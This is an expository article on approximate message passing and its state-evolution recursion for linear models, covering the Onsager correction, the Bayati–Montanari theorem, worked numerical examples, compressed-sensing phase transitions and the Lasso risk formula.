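# State evolution of approximate message passing as a predictor of learning dynamics in linear models

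## The linear model, the algorithms and the state-evolution recursion

Approximate message passing (AMP) is a family of iterative algorithms for estimating many unknown quantities from noisy linear measurements. Each step takes two multiplications by the data matrix, the same as a step of gradient descent. AMP is unusual in that its error can be predicted before anyone runs it. When there are many measurements and many unknowns, a recursion over a single number, called state evolution, gives the error after every step. Versions of the recursion with extra memory terms predict the error of gradient descent, stochastic gradient descent and Langevin sampling, a noisy variant of gradient descent that draws samples from a probability distribution.

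Many statisticians value this predictive use more than the algorithm itself. *A unifying tutorial on Approximate Message Passing* (Feng, Venkataramanan and colleagues, 2022) describes AMP as useful for the Lasso, a popular sparse regression method, mainly because it gives insight into the estimator's statistical properties, and secondarily because it computes the estimator quickly.

### Estimating a linear model

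A linear model has the form

y = Xβ + ε.

Here y is a vector of n observations, and X is the design matrix, with one row for each observation and one column for each of p features. The vector β holds the p unknown coefficients, and ε holds n independent noise terms with mean 0 and variance σ². For example, the model could predict blood pressure in n patients from p genetic markers. In a generalised linear model, each observation still depends on β only through the product of one row of X with β, but possibly through a non-linear or random function, as when the outcome is yes or no.

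Throughout, the entries of X are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/n. With this scaling, every column has squared length close to 1, so the total signal a coefficient contributes to y barely depends on n.

There are two standard ways to estimate β. Empirical risk minimisation picks the vector b with the smallest loss on the training data, often plus a penalty:

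minimise ½‖y − Xb‖² + Σⱼ ρ(bⱼ).

With ρ = 0 this is ordinary least squares. A quadratic ρ gives ridge regression, and an absolute value gives the Lasso. The usual way to find a minimiser is gradient descent. Without a penalty it starts from b₀ = 0 and repeats

bₜ₊₁ = bₜ + s Xᵀ(y − Xbₜ),

where s is the step size and Xᵀ is the transpose of X. The vector y − Xbₜ is the residual, the part of the observations that the current estimate leaves unexplained. Multiplying it by Xᵀ measures how strongly each feature correlates with that unexplained part.

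The Bayesian approach instead treats the coefficients as independent draws from a prior distribution. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior distribution for β, whose density at b is proportional to the prior density times exp(−‖y − Xb‖²/(2σ²)) when the noise is Gaussian. The posterior mean has the smallest expected squared error of any estimator if the prior is correct. Computing it requires integrals over p dimensions, which have no closed form for most priors.

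State evolution concerns the proportional regime, in which n and p both grow while n/p tends to a fixed number δ. The diagonal entries of XᵀX are close to 1, and the off-diagonal entries are random, with size about 1/√n. If p stayed fixed while n grew, the off-diagonal entries would become negligible and each coefficient could be estimated on its own. In the proportional regime, each row has about p off-diagonal entries, and their squares add up to about p/n = 1/δ. Errors in some coefficients therefore affect the estimates of the others, however large the problem is. Because of this interference, the squared error per coefficient of ordinary least squares tends to σ²δ/(δ − 1), which at δ = 2 is twice its value without interference.

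### The AMP iteration and its recursion

AMP starts from b₀ = 0 and repeats three operations for t = 0, 1, 2 and so on:

rₜ = y − Xbₜ + (1/δ) ⟨η′ₜ₋₁(sₜ₋₁)⟩ rₜ₋₁

sₜ = bₜ + Xᵀrₜ

bₜ₊₁ = ηₜ(sₜ)

The vector bₜ is the estimate of β after t steps, and rₜ is a corrected residual. The denoiser ηₜ is a real function of one real variable, applied to each coordinate of sₜ separately. Its derivative is η′ₜ, and the angle brackets denote the average over the p coordinates. The last term of the first line, a multiple of the previous residual, is the Onsager term. It is zero at t = 0 because there is no earlier residual.

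Without the Onsager term, AMP with ηₜ(x) = x becomes gradient descent with step size 1. With soft thresholding, which moves every value towards zero and sets the small ones to exactly zero, it becomes iterative soft thresholding, a standard algorithm for the Lasso. *Deriving Approximate Message Passing from the Convex Gaussian Min-Max Theorem* (2026) describes AMP as having the same update as iterative soft thresholding but a different residual.

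State evolution for this iteration is

τ²ₜ₊₁ = σ² + (1/δ) E[(ηₜ(B + τₜZ) − B)²], starting from τ²₀ = σ² + E[B²]/δ.

The distribution of B is the limiting distribution of the entries of β, so one can think of B as a randomly chosen entry of β. Z is a standard normal variable independent of B. The sum B + τₜZ models a coordinate of sₜ, the estimate just before denoising, as the true coefficient plus Gaussian noise. The variance of this noise, τₜ², is the effective noise. The expectation on the right is the mean squared error after denoising, which the recursion uses to compute the effective noise of the next step. The recursion takes σ², δ, the distribution of B and the denoisers as inputs, and does not use X or y themselves.

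Two consequences make τₜ² a useful number to track. Rearranging the recursion gives the mean squared error of the estimate itself:

(1/p)‖bₜ − β‖² → δ(τₜ² − σ²).

The effective noise variance τₜ² is also the expected squared error when bₜ is used to predict a new observation. For a fresh row x with entries of variance 1/n, the prediction error is the new noise term plus x·(β − bₜ). The second part has variance ‖bₜ − β‖²/n, which is the mean squared error divided by δ, and adding the noise variance gives τₜ². A single run is enough to estimate τₜ², because ‖rₜ‖²/n converges to it. *On the State Evolution of Approximate Message Passing with Discontinuous Denoisers* (Ranasinghe, Takahashi and de Abreu, 2026) uses this estimate inside the algorithm.

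If the distribution of B is known, the conditional-mean denoiser ηₜ(x) = E[B | B + τₜZ = x] minimises the right-hand side of the recursion, because it estimates a coefficient from its noisy copy with the smallest mean squared error.

Setting ηₜ(x) = x is a quick check of the recursion, which becomes τ²ₜ₊₁ = σ² + τₜ²/δ. For δ > 1, τₜ² converges to σ²δ/(δ − 1). The mean squared error converges to the same value, which is the known error of least squares. For δ < 1, τₜ² grows without limit. There are then more unknowns than observations, so least squares has no unique solution.

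### Deriving the recursion with a fresh matrix at each step

The shortest route to the recursion changes the algorithm. Bayati and Montanari (2010), in *The dynamics of message passing on dense graphs*, drop the Onsager term and draw a new matrix X(t) at every step, with new observations y(t) = X(t)β + ε to match. Nobody could run this on a single data set, but it is easy to analyse. Substituting y(t) into the update gives

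sₜ = β + X(t)ᵀε + (I − X(t)ᵀX(t))(bₜ − β),

where I is the identity matrix. So sₜ is the truth plus two error terms.

Each coordinate of X(t)ᵀε is a sum of n independent matrix entries, each multiplied by a noise entry, so it is approximately normal with variance ‖ε‖²/n, which tends to σ². In the other term, (I − X(t)ᵀX(t))(bₜ − β), the entries of the matrix are approximately normal with mean 0 and variance about 1/n, and any two distinct entries are nearly independent. Each coordinate of the product is a sum of p of these entries, each multiplied by the current error in one coefficient, so its variance is about ‖bₜ − β‖²/n, the mean squared error divided by δ. This step is valid only because X(t) is new and therefore independent of bₜ.

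The two error terms are nearly uncorrelated, and their variances sum to τₜ², which is σ² plus the mean squared error divided by δ. Each coordinate of sₜ then behaves like B + τₜZ. The denoiser turns it into ηₜ(B + τₜZ), so the new mean squared error is E[(ηₜ(B + τₜZ) − B)²]. Dividing this error by δ and adding σ² gives τ²ₜ₊₁.

### What goes wrong with a reused matrix, and the repair

In a real problem, X stays the same from step to step, so the estimate bₜ depends on X, and this dependence does not fade as the problem grows. *A Simple Derivation of AMP and its State Evolution via First-Order Cancellation* (Schniter, 2019) traces the dependence term by term for the simple case where every entry of X is +1/√n or −1/√n.

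Look at coordinate i of Xbₜ, which is the sum over l of Xᵢₗ times the l-th coefficient estimate. That estimate is ηₜ₋₁ evaluated at coordinate l of sₜ₋₁, and coordinate l of sₜ₋₁ includes the piece Xᵢₗ rₜ₋₁(i), because the previous step multiplied the residual by the same matrix. To first order in this small piece,

bₜ(l) ≈ [a part without Xᵢₗ] + Xᵢₗ rₜ₋₁(i) η′ₜ₋₁(sₜ₋₁(l)).

Now multiply by Xᵢₗ and add over l. The second part contributes Xᵢₗ² rₜ₋₁(i) η′ₜ₋₁(sₜ₋₁(l)) for each l, and Xᵢₗ² equals 1/n whatever the sign of Xᵢₗ. Each contribution is tiny, but there are p of them and the random signs no longer cancel. The total is

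(1/δ) ⟨η′ₜ₋₁(sₜ₋₁)⟩ rₜ₋₁(i).

So Xbₜ contains a multiple of the previous residual, and the plain residual y − Xbₜ contains its negative. The Onsager term adds back exactly this multiple. Schniter checks that what remains after the cancellation is of order 1/√n. The error in coordinate j of sₜ is then a sum of products of entries of X with quantities that barely depend on them, so the central limit theorem applies as it did for fresh matrices, with the same two variances and the same recursion.

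The argument stops being a proof at "barely depend." Schniter assumes that Xᵢₗ is fully independent of what remains of sₜ₋₁ after removing Xᵢₗ's direct contribution, and he acknowledges that the true dependence is weak but not zero. This assumption matters because if the sign of every Xᵢₗ matched the sign of the number it multiplies, the sum over l would be of order √n instead of order 1, even if each entry had the right size.

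Bayati and Montanari cite numerical studies in which iterative soft thresholding, which omits the correction, behaves very differently from AMP and does not follow state evolution even in the limit of large problems.

### Origins in spin glasses and coding theory

The Onsager correction, named after the physical chemist Lars Onsager, is older than AMP. It comes from the physics of spin glasses, model magnets in which N spins, each +1 or −1, interact through random couplings gᵢⱼ of variance 1/N. Let mᵢ be the average value of spin i, h an external field, κ the inverse temperature and q the average of the mᵢ². Thouless, Anderson and Palmer derived the equation mᵢ = tanh(h + κ Σⱼ gᵢⱼmⱼ − κ²(1 − q)mᵢ), in which the last term is the correction. A naive theory omits this term and is wrong, because mⱼ itself responds to spin i through the same coupling gᵢⱼ.

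Bolthausen (2012), in *An iterative construction of solutions of the TAP equations*, compares it to the Itô correction of stochastic calculus, the extra second-order term in the chain rule for functions of a random walk. Both survive for the same reason: the squares of many small random numbers add up to something that does not vanish, here Σⱼ gᵢⱼ² ≈ 1. Bolthausen also turned the equation into an iteration,

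mₖ₊₁ = tanh(h + κ(g mₖ − κ(1 − q) mₖ₋₁)),

and proved that it converges when the temperature is high enough. The coefficient κ(1 − q) is the average derivative of the function x ↦ tanh(h + κx), so this is already an AMP iteration, with a symmetric matrix g and a tanh in place of the denoiser.

The other half came from coding theory, where Robert Gallager introduced an iterative decoding method in the 1960s that later became known as belief propagation. Nodes of a graph send each other messages, each a provisional probability distribution for one unknown. In the 1980s, physicists developed the closely related cavity method without knowing of the decoding work. Montanari (2026), in *Spin Glass Concepts in Computer Science, Statistics, and Learning*, dates the meeting of the two traditions to between 2000 and 2005. By then, coding theorists had density evolution, which predicts the error of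 belief propagation after each round. Their justification relied on sparse graphs with very few short loops, so that the messages arriving at a node are nearly independent.

In a linear model with a dense X, by contrast, every observation involves every coefficient. Belief propagation would need 2np messages in each round, each a distribution on the real line. *Message Passing Algorithms for Compressed Sensing* (Donoho, Maleki and Montanari, 2009) found that the density of X makes the problem tractable. Each message from an observation combines so many terms that it is nearly Gaussian and can be described by a mean and a variance. The messages leaving any one node are also almost identical, so they can be replaced by a single number per node plus small deviations of order 1/√p. The sum of these deviations over all nodes produces the Onsager term. The derivation controlled the approximation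 for only a single step, leaving open whether small errors could accumulate over several steps.

### The theorem

Bayati and Montanari did not need to settle that question. Their paper, posted in 2010 and printed in 2011, proves state evolution for the AMP iteration itself, and the proof does not pass through belief propagation. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The entries of X are independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 1/n, and n/p tends to a finite positive δ.
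- The distribution of the entries of β converges to the distribution of B, and its moments up to order 2k − 2 converge as well, for some k ≥ 2. The entries of β need not be random.
- The noise entries are independent draws from one distribution with a finite moment of order 2k − 2. They need not be Gaussian.
- Every denoiser ηₜ is Lipschitz, meaning that its slope never exceeds some fixed bound.

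Then, for every fixed t and every function ψ of two variables that is pseudo-Lipschitz of order k (roughly, continuous and growing no faster than a polynomial of degree k), with probability one

(1/p) Σⱼ ψ(bₜ₊₁(j), βⱼ) → E[ψ(ηₜ(B + τₜZ), B)].

Choosing ψ(a, c) = (a − c)² gives the mean squared error, for which k = 2 and finite second moments are enough. The theorem uses the same one-dimensional model to give the averages of other functions ψ, such as the mean absolute error. Bayati and Montanari also derive a decoupling principle, under which a few coordinates picked at random become independent in the limit, each distributed as ηₜ(B + τₜZ).

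The statement applies to a fixed number of steps as n and p go to infinity. Bayati and Montanari's *The LASSO risk for gaussian matrices* (2010) takes the limits in the same order, dimension first and iterations second, and describes the result as applying to a large but finite number of iterations. How fast the error shrinks at finite n and how non-Gaussian data matrices behave are separate questions.

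Without the Lipschitz condition, state evolution can fail under the usual Onsager correction. The sign function, for example, is flat except for one jump, so its average derivative is zero and the Onsager term disappears, but the dependence it should cancel remains. Ranasinghe and colleagues prove that state evolution holds again once the coefficient includes the size of each jump times the density of the input at that point.

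The proof uses an idea that Bolthausen had presented at a workshop in 2009. It works with the distribution of X given the iterates so far, because the distribution of bₜ given X is not useful. Those iterates amount to linear measurements of X, and a Gaussian matrix conditioned on linear measurements is a known matrix plus a fresh Gaussian matrix restricted to the directions not yet measured. At the first step, the residual r₀ = y depends on X only through u = Xβ. Given u, the matrix X equals uβᵀ/‖β‖² plus a fresh Gaussian part acting on directions orthogonal to β. In the product Xᵀr₀, the known part gives β times uᵀr₀/‖β‖², a factor that tends to 1, and the fresh part gives Gaussian noise of variance ‖r₀‖²/n, which tends to τ₀². At later steps the known part also includes combinations of earlier Gaussian vectors and a multiple of an earlier iterate. Stein's lemma, the identity E[Z f(Z)] =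 E[f′(Z)], shows that the coefficient of that iterate is the average derivative in the Onsager term, so the two terms cancel. Induction over t, with a law of large numbers at each step, completes the proof.

### How the errors at different steps are related

The same induction yields more than a variance for each step. Write the pre-denoising estimate at step t as β plus an error vector. Bayati and Montanari show that the errors at steps 0, 1, …, t are jointly Gaussian: a typical coordinate behaves like (B + G₀, B + G₁, …, B + Gₜ), where the G's are correlated normal variables independent of B. To write their covariances, let D₀ = −B and Dₜ = ηₜ₋₁(B + Gₜ₋₁) − B for t ≥ 1, so that Dₜ models one coordinate of the error in bₜ. Then

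E[GₛGₜ] = σ² + (1/δ) E[DₛDₜ].

This is the original recursion when s = t and a two-time covariance when s ≠ t. A computer can fill in the table of covariances step by step, because the right-hand side involves only G's from earlier steps. For AMP with a symmetric Gaussian matrix, *Fourier Analysis of Iterative Algorithms* (2024) gives the shorter rule E[Wₛ₊₁Wₜ₊₁] = E[fₛfₜ], where the W's are the limiting iterates and fₛ and fₜ are the functions applied to them at steps s and t. Montanari states the version in which each function may depend on all earlier iterates.

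The fresh-matrix argument describes the errors at each single step correctly but gets their correlations across steps wrong. If a new X(t) were drawn at every step, the errors at different steps would be uncorrelated. The real algorithm reuses X, so these errors share the same noise and the same matrix, and their correlation is often high. The correlations matter for any question about the path of an algorithm, such as how far the estimate moves between two steps, and for any algorithm that combines several past iterates.

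### A worked example with a linear denoiser

When B is normal with mean 0 and variance v², the best denoiser is a straight line, ηₜ(x) = λₜx with λₜ = v²/(v² + τₜ²). It shrinks each noisy coefficient towards zero, by more when the noise is larger. The recursion simplifies to

τ²ₜ₊₁ = σ² + (1/δ) v²τₜ²/(v² + τₜ²).

With twice as many observations as coefficients (δ = 2), v² = 1 and σ² = 0.25, the recursion starts at τ₀² = 0.25 + ½ = 0.75. The first step gives τ₁² = 0.25 + ½ × 0.75/1.75 ≈ 0.464.

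| Step t | Effective noise τₜ² | Shrinkage factor λₜ | Mean squared error of bₜ, 2(τₜ² − 0.25) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.750 | 0.571 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.464 | 0.683 | 0.429 |
| 2 | 0.409 | 0.710 | 0.317 |
| 3 | 0.395 | 0.717 | 0.290 |
| limit | 0.390 | 0.719 | 0.281 |

The mean squared error starts at 1 because the initial estimate b₀ = 0 misses every coefficient by its full value. Most of the reduction comes in the first step, and after that the distance to the limit shrinks by a factor of about four per step. The limit of τ² is the positive solution of τ⁴ + 0.25τ² − 0.25 = 0. With half as many observations as coefficients (δ = 0.5), the same calculation gives a limiting mean squared error of 0.588.

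Bayati and Montanari note that the limit matches an earlier, independent calculation. For a Gaussian prior and Gaussian noise, the posterior mean is the ridge regression estimate, and information theorists had computed its error for random matrices years before from the limiting distribution of the eigenvalues of XᵀX. In this example both calculations give 0.281, so AMP reaches the best possible error without inverting a matrix.

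The covariance of the noise at steps 0 and 1 is E[G₀G₁] = 0.25 + ½(1 − 0.571) = 0.464, which equals τ₁². The same holds for later steps, where the covariance between two steps equals the variance at the later one. The noise at step 0 is therefore the noise at step 1 plus an independent term, and the correlation between them is 0.79. The mean squared distance between b₁ and b₂ is 0.111. It would be 0.474 if the noise at the two steps were independent, as in the fresh-matrix argument.

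The joint law also shows what happens if someone runs the second step without the Onsager term. The missing piece is (λ₀/δ)Xᵀr₀, or 0.286 s₀, so the uncorrected estimate is s₁ − 0.286 s₀. Both s₀ and s₁ are centred on β, which means that the uncorrected estimate is centred on 0.714β, with noise of variance

0.464 + 0.286² × 0.75 − 2 × 0.286 × 0.464 = 0.260.

The uncorrected vector's total squared error, including the bias, is 0.342, compared with 0.464 for AMP. The Onsager term therefore does not lower the raw error of this intermediate estimate. But dividing the uncorrected vector by 0.714 to remove the bias raises its noise variance to 0.51, so it carries less information about β than AMP's vector does. State evolution would have wrongly predicted an error of 0.464 and an estimate centred on β.

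## Sparse regression with soft thresholding, and the Lasso

AMP and state evolution began in compressed sensing, the recovery of a vector β from fewer observations than it has coefficients. When n is smaller than p, infinitely many vectors b satisfy y = Xb even without noise. Recovery is possible when β is sparse, meaning that most of its coefficients are zero, and the algorithm has to find this sparse solution. One application is magnetic resonance imaging, where taking fewer measurements per image can shorten scans. AMP and state evolution soon led to the first rigorous formula for the error of the Lasso, which statisticians use far more widely than AMP.

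### Soft thresholding in two algorithms

With threshold θ, soft thresholding is the function

η(x; θ) = x − θ if x > θ, 0 if −θ ≤ x ≤ θ, and x + θ if x < −θ.

This function solves a Lasso problem with a single coefficient, because η(x; θ) is the value of b that minimises ½(b − x)² + θ|b|. The full Lasso chooses the vector b that minimises

½‖y − Xb‖² + λ Σⱼ |bⱼ|,

where a larger penalty λ > 0 sets more coefficients to exactly zero. For a general X there is no closed formula for the minimiser. Iterative soft thresholding reaches it by repeating a gradient step on the squared error followed by a soft threshold:

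bₜ₊₁ = η(bₜ + s Xᵀ(y − Xbₜ); sλ).

With a small enough step size s, this converges to the Lasso solution.

AMP uses the same function as its denoiser, with step size 1 and a threshold that follows the effective noise:

rₜ = y − Xbₜ + ωₜ rₜ₋₁

bₜ₊₁ = η(bₜ + Xᵀrₜ; ατₜ)

Here ωₜ is the Onsager coefficient. The slope of η is 1 where its output is non-zero and 0 elsewhere, so ωₜ is the number of non-zero entries of bₜ divided by n. The constant α is the threshold in standard deviations of the effective noise. With α = 2, for example, a coefficient whose true value is zero is estimated as non-zero 4.6% of the time. This rate is the same at every step because the threshold falls in proportion to the noise.

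Since the threshold depends only on τₜ, state evolution remains a recursion in one number, τ²ₜ₊₁ = F(τₜ²), with

F(τ²) = σ² + (1/δ) E[(η(B + τZ; ατ) − B)²].

### When the error goes to zero

Donoho and colleagues studied this recursion in 2009 without noise, so that exact recovery was possible. With σ² = 0, the mean squared error e of an estimate equals δτ², and one can write the recursion directly in terms of e. They called the resulting function the MSE map:

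Ψ(e) = E[(η(B + √(e/δ) Z; α√(e/δ)) − B)²].

Zero is always a fixed point of Ψ, because a perfect estimate stays perfect. Whether the recursion converges to it depends on the slope of Ψ at zero. Donoho and colleagues showed that Ψ is concave, so its graph lies below its tangent at zero. If the slope there is less than 1, each step multiplies the error by at most that slope, and the error shrinks exponentially to zero. If the slope is greater than 1, zero is unstable and, provided α is not too small, a second fixed point appears at a positive error. The recursion then settles there, and AMP never recovers β.

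To compute the slope, let ε be the fraction of non-zero coefficients and suppose that τ is very small.

A non-zero coefficient is then much larger than both the noise and the threshold. It passes the threshold, but is shifted towards zero by ατ and has noise of variance τ², so its expected squared error is τ²(1 + α²).

A zero coefficient contributes an error only if the noise alone exceeds the threshold. Its expected squared error is τ²R₀(α), where

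R₀(α) = 2[(1 + α²)Φ(−α) − αφ(α)],

and Φ and φ are the distribution function and the density of a standard normal variable. Averaging over both kinds of coefficient and using e = δτ² gives

slope at zero = (1/δ)[ε(1 + α²) + (1 − ε)R₀(α)].

Setting the slope to 1 and solving for ε/δ gives the sparsity boundary. The ratio ε/δ, which the compressed-sensing literature calls ρ, is the number of non-zero coefficients per observation. AMP with a well-chosen α succeeds if ρ is below

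ρ(δ) = max over α of [1 − R₀(α)/δ] / [1 + α² − R₀(α)].

This formula depends on the number of non-zero coefficients but not on their values. With 1,000 coefficients and 500 observations, δ = 0.5, the best α is about 0.88 and ρ(0.5) is about 0.386, so AMP can recover β with up to about 193 non-zero coefficients. With α = 2, the limit falls to about 98. A higher threshold removes more noise, but it also shifts every non-zero coefficient by more, and at this δ the larger shift adds more error than the noise would have.

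*Accurate Prediction of Phase Transitions in Compressed Sensing* (Donoho, Johnstone and Montanari, 2013) explains why a one-dimensional denoising problem governs the number of observations needed. Suppose we observe a sparse vector directly in Gaussian noise of variance 1 and soft-threshold the observation. The mean squared error is at most ε(1 + α²) + (1 − ε)R₀(α), whatever the non-zero values are. Let M(ε) be the smallest value of this bound over all α. In AMP, the noise has variance τ², so the error after one step is at most M(ε)τ², and the next effective noise is at most M(ε)τ²/δ. The noise therefore shrinks from step to step if δ > M(ε), and the boundary is δ = M(ε). The paper also reports tests of this rule, with M recomputed for each denoiser, on signals with other structure, such as piecewise-constant and monotone ones.

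### Agreement with convex optimisation, and the experiments

The standard method for compressed sensing in 2009 was to minimise Σⱼ|bⱼ| among all vectors b with Xb = y. This is a linear program and the limit of the Lasso as λ goes to zero. Donoho and Jared Tanner had already worked out where it succeeds by counting how many faces of a high-dimensional polytope survive a random projection to n dimensions. Their formulas are long and look nothing like the one above.

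Donoho and colleagues computed both boundaries and found that they agree to numerical precision for every δ between 0 and 1. They proved the agreement for sparse vectors only in the limit of very small δ, where both boundaries behave like ρ = 1/(2 log(1/δ)). They also showed that, in this limit, no other coordinate-wise denoiser improves the boundary if it has to work for every distribution of non-zero values. This result does not apply to a Bayes-optimal denoiser, which uses the distribution of B.

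The agreement extends to two variants. If the coefficients are known to be non-negative, a one-sided threshold replaces the two-sided one and R₀ halves, which raises the boundary. In the second variant, the coefficients lie between −1 and 1, with most of them exactly at one of the two ends, and the denoiser clips its input to that interval. Near zero error, clipping removes half of the noise variance from a coefficient at an end and none from a coefficient in the interior. The slope is therefore (1 + ε)/(2δ), where ε now stands for the fraction of coefficients in the interior, and the boundary is ρ = 2 − 1/δ. The geometric formula is exactly the same here. With fewer than half as many observations as coefficients (δ < 0.5), the boundary is zero, so knowing the bounds does not help.

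To test the boundary on actual runs, Donoho and colleagues ran AMP for 1,000 iterations on vectors with 1,000 coefficients. They generated 50 random problems at each point of a grid over δ and ρ, and recorded the value of ρ at which half of the runs succeeded for each δ. The empirical boundary followed the theoretical curve in all three variants. A similar test used 2,000 coefficients and drew the non-zero values from uniform, two-valued, Gaussian and Cauchy distributions. The success rates looked similar for all four, although the Cauchy distribution has infinite variance.

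Predicting the whole path of a run is a stronger test of state evolution than predicting its end point, so they also compared state evolution with AMP at every iteration. They did this in three settings with 3,000 to 5,000 coefficients, averaging over 200 random problems in each. They tracked the error on the non-zero coefficients, the share of non-zero coefficients that AMP set to zero, and the share of true zeros that it made non-zero. In most of the plots the predicted and measured curves are so close that one hides the other.

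The number of iterations needed for a given accuracy should therefore not grow with the size of the problem. Donoho and colleagues confirmed this for p between about one thousand and 262,000, using matrices made from randomly chosen rows of a Fourier transform. They also used this kind of matrix to compare the speed of AMP with that of LARS, the existing iterative algorithm whose boundary came closest to that of the linear program. With 32,768 coefficients, 3,280 observations and 440 non-zeros, AMP took 2.3 seconds and LARS took 23.5. The difference was much smaller for very sparse vectors. With 80 non-zeros among 16,384 coefficients, AMP took 1.3 seconds and LARS took 1.5.

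### Plain iterative thresholding does not follow the recursion

Engineers had long justified iterative thresholding by treating the interference between coefficients as fresh Gaussian noise at each step, which leads to the same recursion. If this assumption were correct, plain iterative thresholding would recover sparse vectors as well as linear programming does, with a fraction of the computation.

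Donoho and colleagues reported that state evolution fails to describe the measured error of iterative thresholding, and that the algorithm's boundary is well below that of linear programming even with the best tuning. Their evidence on tuning came from *Optimally Tuned Iterative Reconstruction Algorithms for Compressed Sensing* (Maleki and Donoho, 2009), which used several years of processor time to find the best settings for iterative thresholding and a second family of algorithms. In a follow-up paper, Donoho and colleagues plotted AMP against plain soft thresholding for 1,000 coefficients. The AMP boundary is close to the prediction, and the plain algorithm's boundary is substantially lower.

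Their explanation is that the entries of the estimate become strongly dependent after the first iteration. A short calculation shows how large the neglected term is where it matters most. At the boundary with the best α, the derivative of ε(1 + α²) + (1 − ε)R₀(α) with respect to α is zero and its value is δ. Combining the two conditions gives

ε + (1 − ε) · 2Φ(−α) = δ.

The left side is the fraction of entries that pass the threshold when the error is small. These are all of the true non-zeros and some of the true zeros. The estimate therefore has about as many non-zero entries as there are observations, and ωₜ is close to 1. Near the boundary, the Onsager term adds back almost all of the previous residual, so leaving it out drastically changes the algorithm.

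Predicting the uncorrected algorithm requires a recursion with memory terms. *Rigorous Asymptotics for First-Order Algorithms Through the Dynamical Cavity Method* (Dandi, Gamarnik and colleagues, 2026) proves such a recursion for a class of algorithms that includes both gradient descent and AMP.

### Why an AMP fixed point is a Lasso solution

In noisy problems, the recursion settles at a positive error. What estimate has AMP then found? Bayati and Montanari answer with a short calculation. Suppose that AMP has reached a fixed point, with estimate b, corrected residual r, threshold θ and Onsager coefficient ω. The two lines of the algorithm become

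r = y − Xb + ωr and b = η(b + Xᵀr; θ).

The residual equation gives r = (y − Xb)/(1 − ω), so the corrected residual is the ordinary residual scaled up.

By the definition of soft thresholding, b = η(x; θ) holds exactly when x − b = θv, where vⱼ is the sign of bⱼ if bⱼ is non-zero and any number between −1 and 1 if bⱼ is zero. Here x − b = Xᵀr, so Xᵀr = θv. Substituting for r gives

Xᵀ(y − Xb) = θ(1 − ω) v.

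The optimality condition for the Lasso is Xᵀ(y − Xb) = λv, with the same rule for v. The conditions are identical if

λ = θ(1 − ω).

Every AMP fixed point with ω < 1 minimises the Lasso objective for this value of λ. A fixed point of plain iterative thresholding with step size 1 also solves the Lasso, but with λ = θ. With the same threshold, AMP therefore solves a Lasso problem with a smaller penalty. At the sparsity boundary, ω reaches 1 and λ reaches 0, which is consistent with AMP's agreement with the linear program.

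In practice, users choose λ, not α. The follow-up paper by Donoho and colleagues gives a version of AMP that takes λ as input and updates the threshold by θₜ₊₁ = λ + ωₜ₊₁θₜ. If the threshold converges, its limit satisfies λ = θ(1 − ω), so the algorithm finds the threshold for the chosen λ as it runs.

Predicting the Lasso error also requires the link between α and λ, which Bayati and Montanari call the calibration. State evolution supplies both factors of λ = θ(1 − ω). Let τ* be the fixed point of the recursion for a given α. The threshold is ατ*, and ω is the probability of passing it divided by δ, so

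λ(α) = ατ* [1 − (1/δ) P(|B + τ*Z| ≥ ατ*)].

When τ is very large, the coefficients are negligible next to the noise and F grows with slope R₀(α)/δ. If this slope is 1 or more, the recursion has no finite fixed point. The constant α must therefore exceed α_min, the solution of R₀(α_min) = δ, which is about 0.27 for δ = 0.64. Above α_min, the fixed point is unique and the recursion converges to it from any starting value. As α increases from α_min, λ(α) goes continuously from minus infinity to plus infinity, so every positive λ has a matching α.

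### The Lasso risk theorem

Bayati and Montanari's theorem, which appeared in print in 2012, concerns the Lasso solution itself, whatever algorithm computes it. Let X be Gaussian as before, let σ² and λ be positive, and let B be non-zero with positive probability. Write b̂ for the Lasso solution, and let α be the value that matches λ. Then, with probability one,

(1/p)‖b̂ − β‖² → E[(η(B + τ*Z; ατ*) − B)²] = δ(τ*² − σ²).

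The same holds for averages of other functions of b̂ⱼ and βⱼ that grow at most quadratically. A typical Lasso coefficient is therefore distributed like the true coefficient plus Gaussian noise, after soft thresholding. Earlier rigorous bounds on the Lasso error had an unknown constant factor. Physicists and information theorists had obtained exact expressions with the replica method, which has no general proof.

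The theorem also implies that two different values of α cannot match the same λ. If they did, both would have to give the mean squared error of the one Lasso solution, so they would share the same τ*. Both would also have to give the average absolute value of its coefficients, which strictly decreases as the threshold rises, so their thresholds, and hence the two values of α, would be equal.

The main step of the proof shows that AMP's estimate gets close to the Lasso solution, in the limit where the dimension grows first and the number of iterations second. After many iterations, the estimate nearly satisfies the Lasso optimality condition. When p > n, this does not guarantee that it is close to the solution, because the Lasso objective can be almost flat in some directions, and a vector with nearly the lowest objective value could still be far from the minimiser.

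Bayati and Montanari rule this out by looking at the columns of X for which |vⱼ| is close to 1. These are the columns whose Lasso coefficient is non-zero or nearly so. Since λ is positive, 1 − ω is positive too, so there are fewer of these columns than observations, and they form a well-conditioned matrix. Here the proof uses the covariances between steps to show that the noise at successive steps becomes perfectly correlated, so the set of relevant columns stops changing.

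The convex Gaussian min-max theorem gives another derivation of the error formula, one that involves no algorithm. The theorem compares an optimisation problem containing a Gaussian matrix with a simpler one in which two Gaussian vectors replace the matrix. For the Lasso, it leads to the same equations for τ* and 1 − ω. *Deriving Approximate Message Passing from the Convex Gaussian Min-Max Theorem* also obtains the AMP fixed-point equations, including the Onsager term, from the simpler problem by assuming that both problems have the same solution. One of the two Gaussian vectors then acts as the effective noise. This approach gives only the endpoint because nothing in it corresponds to an iteration.

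### A worked example with a sparse vector

Bayati and Montanari illustrate the map F with δ = 0.64, σ² = 0.2 and α = 2. The coefficients are +1 or −1 with probability 0.064 each, and 0 otherwise, so E[B²] = 0.128. The recursion starts at τ₀² = 0.2 + 0.128/0.64 = 0.4.

To find τ₁², we calculate the expected squared error separately for zero and nonzero coefficients. For a zero coefficient, it is R₀(2)τ₀² = 0.0115 × 0.4 = 0.0046. A coefficient of ±1 is observed with noise of standard deviation 0.632 and soft-thresholded at 1.265. Integrating over the noise gives an expected squared error of 0.814. The mean squared error of b₁ is therefore 0.872 × 0.0046 + 0.128 × 0.814 = 0.108, and τ₁² = 0.2 + 0.108/0.64 = 0.369. Repeating the calculation gives the following values.

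| Step t | Effective noise τₜ² | Threshold 2τₜ | Mean squared error of bₜ, 0.64(τₜ² − 0.2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.4000 | 1.265 | 0.1280 |
| 1 | 0.3691 | 1.215 | 0.1082 |
| 2 | 0.3661 | 1.210 | 0.1063 |
| 3 | 0.3658 | 1.210 | 0.1061 |
| limit | 0.3658 | 1.210 | 0.1061 |

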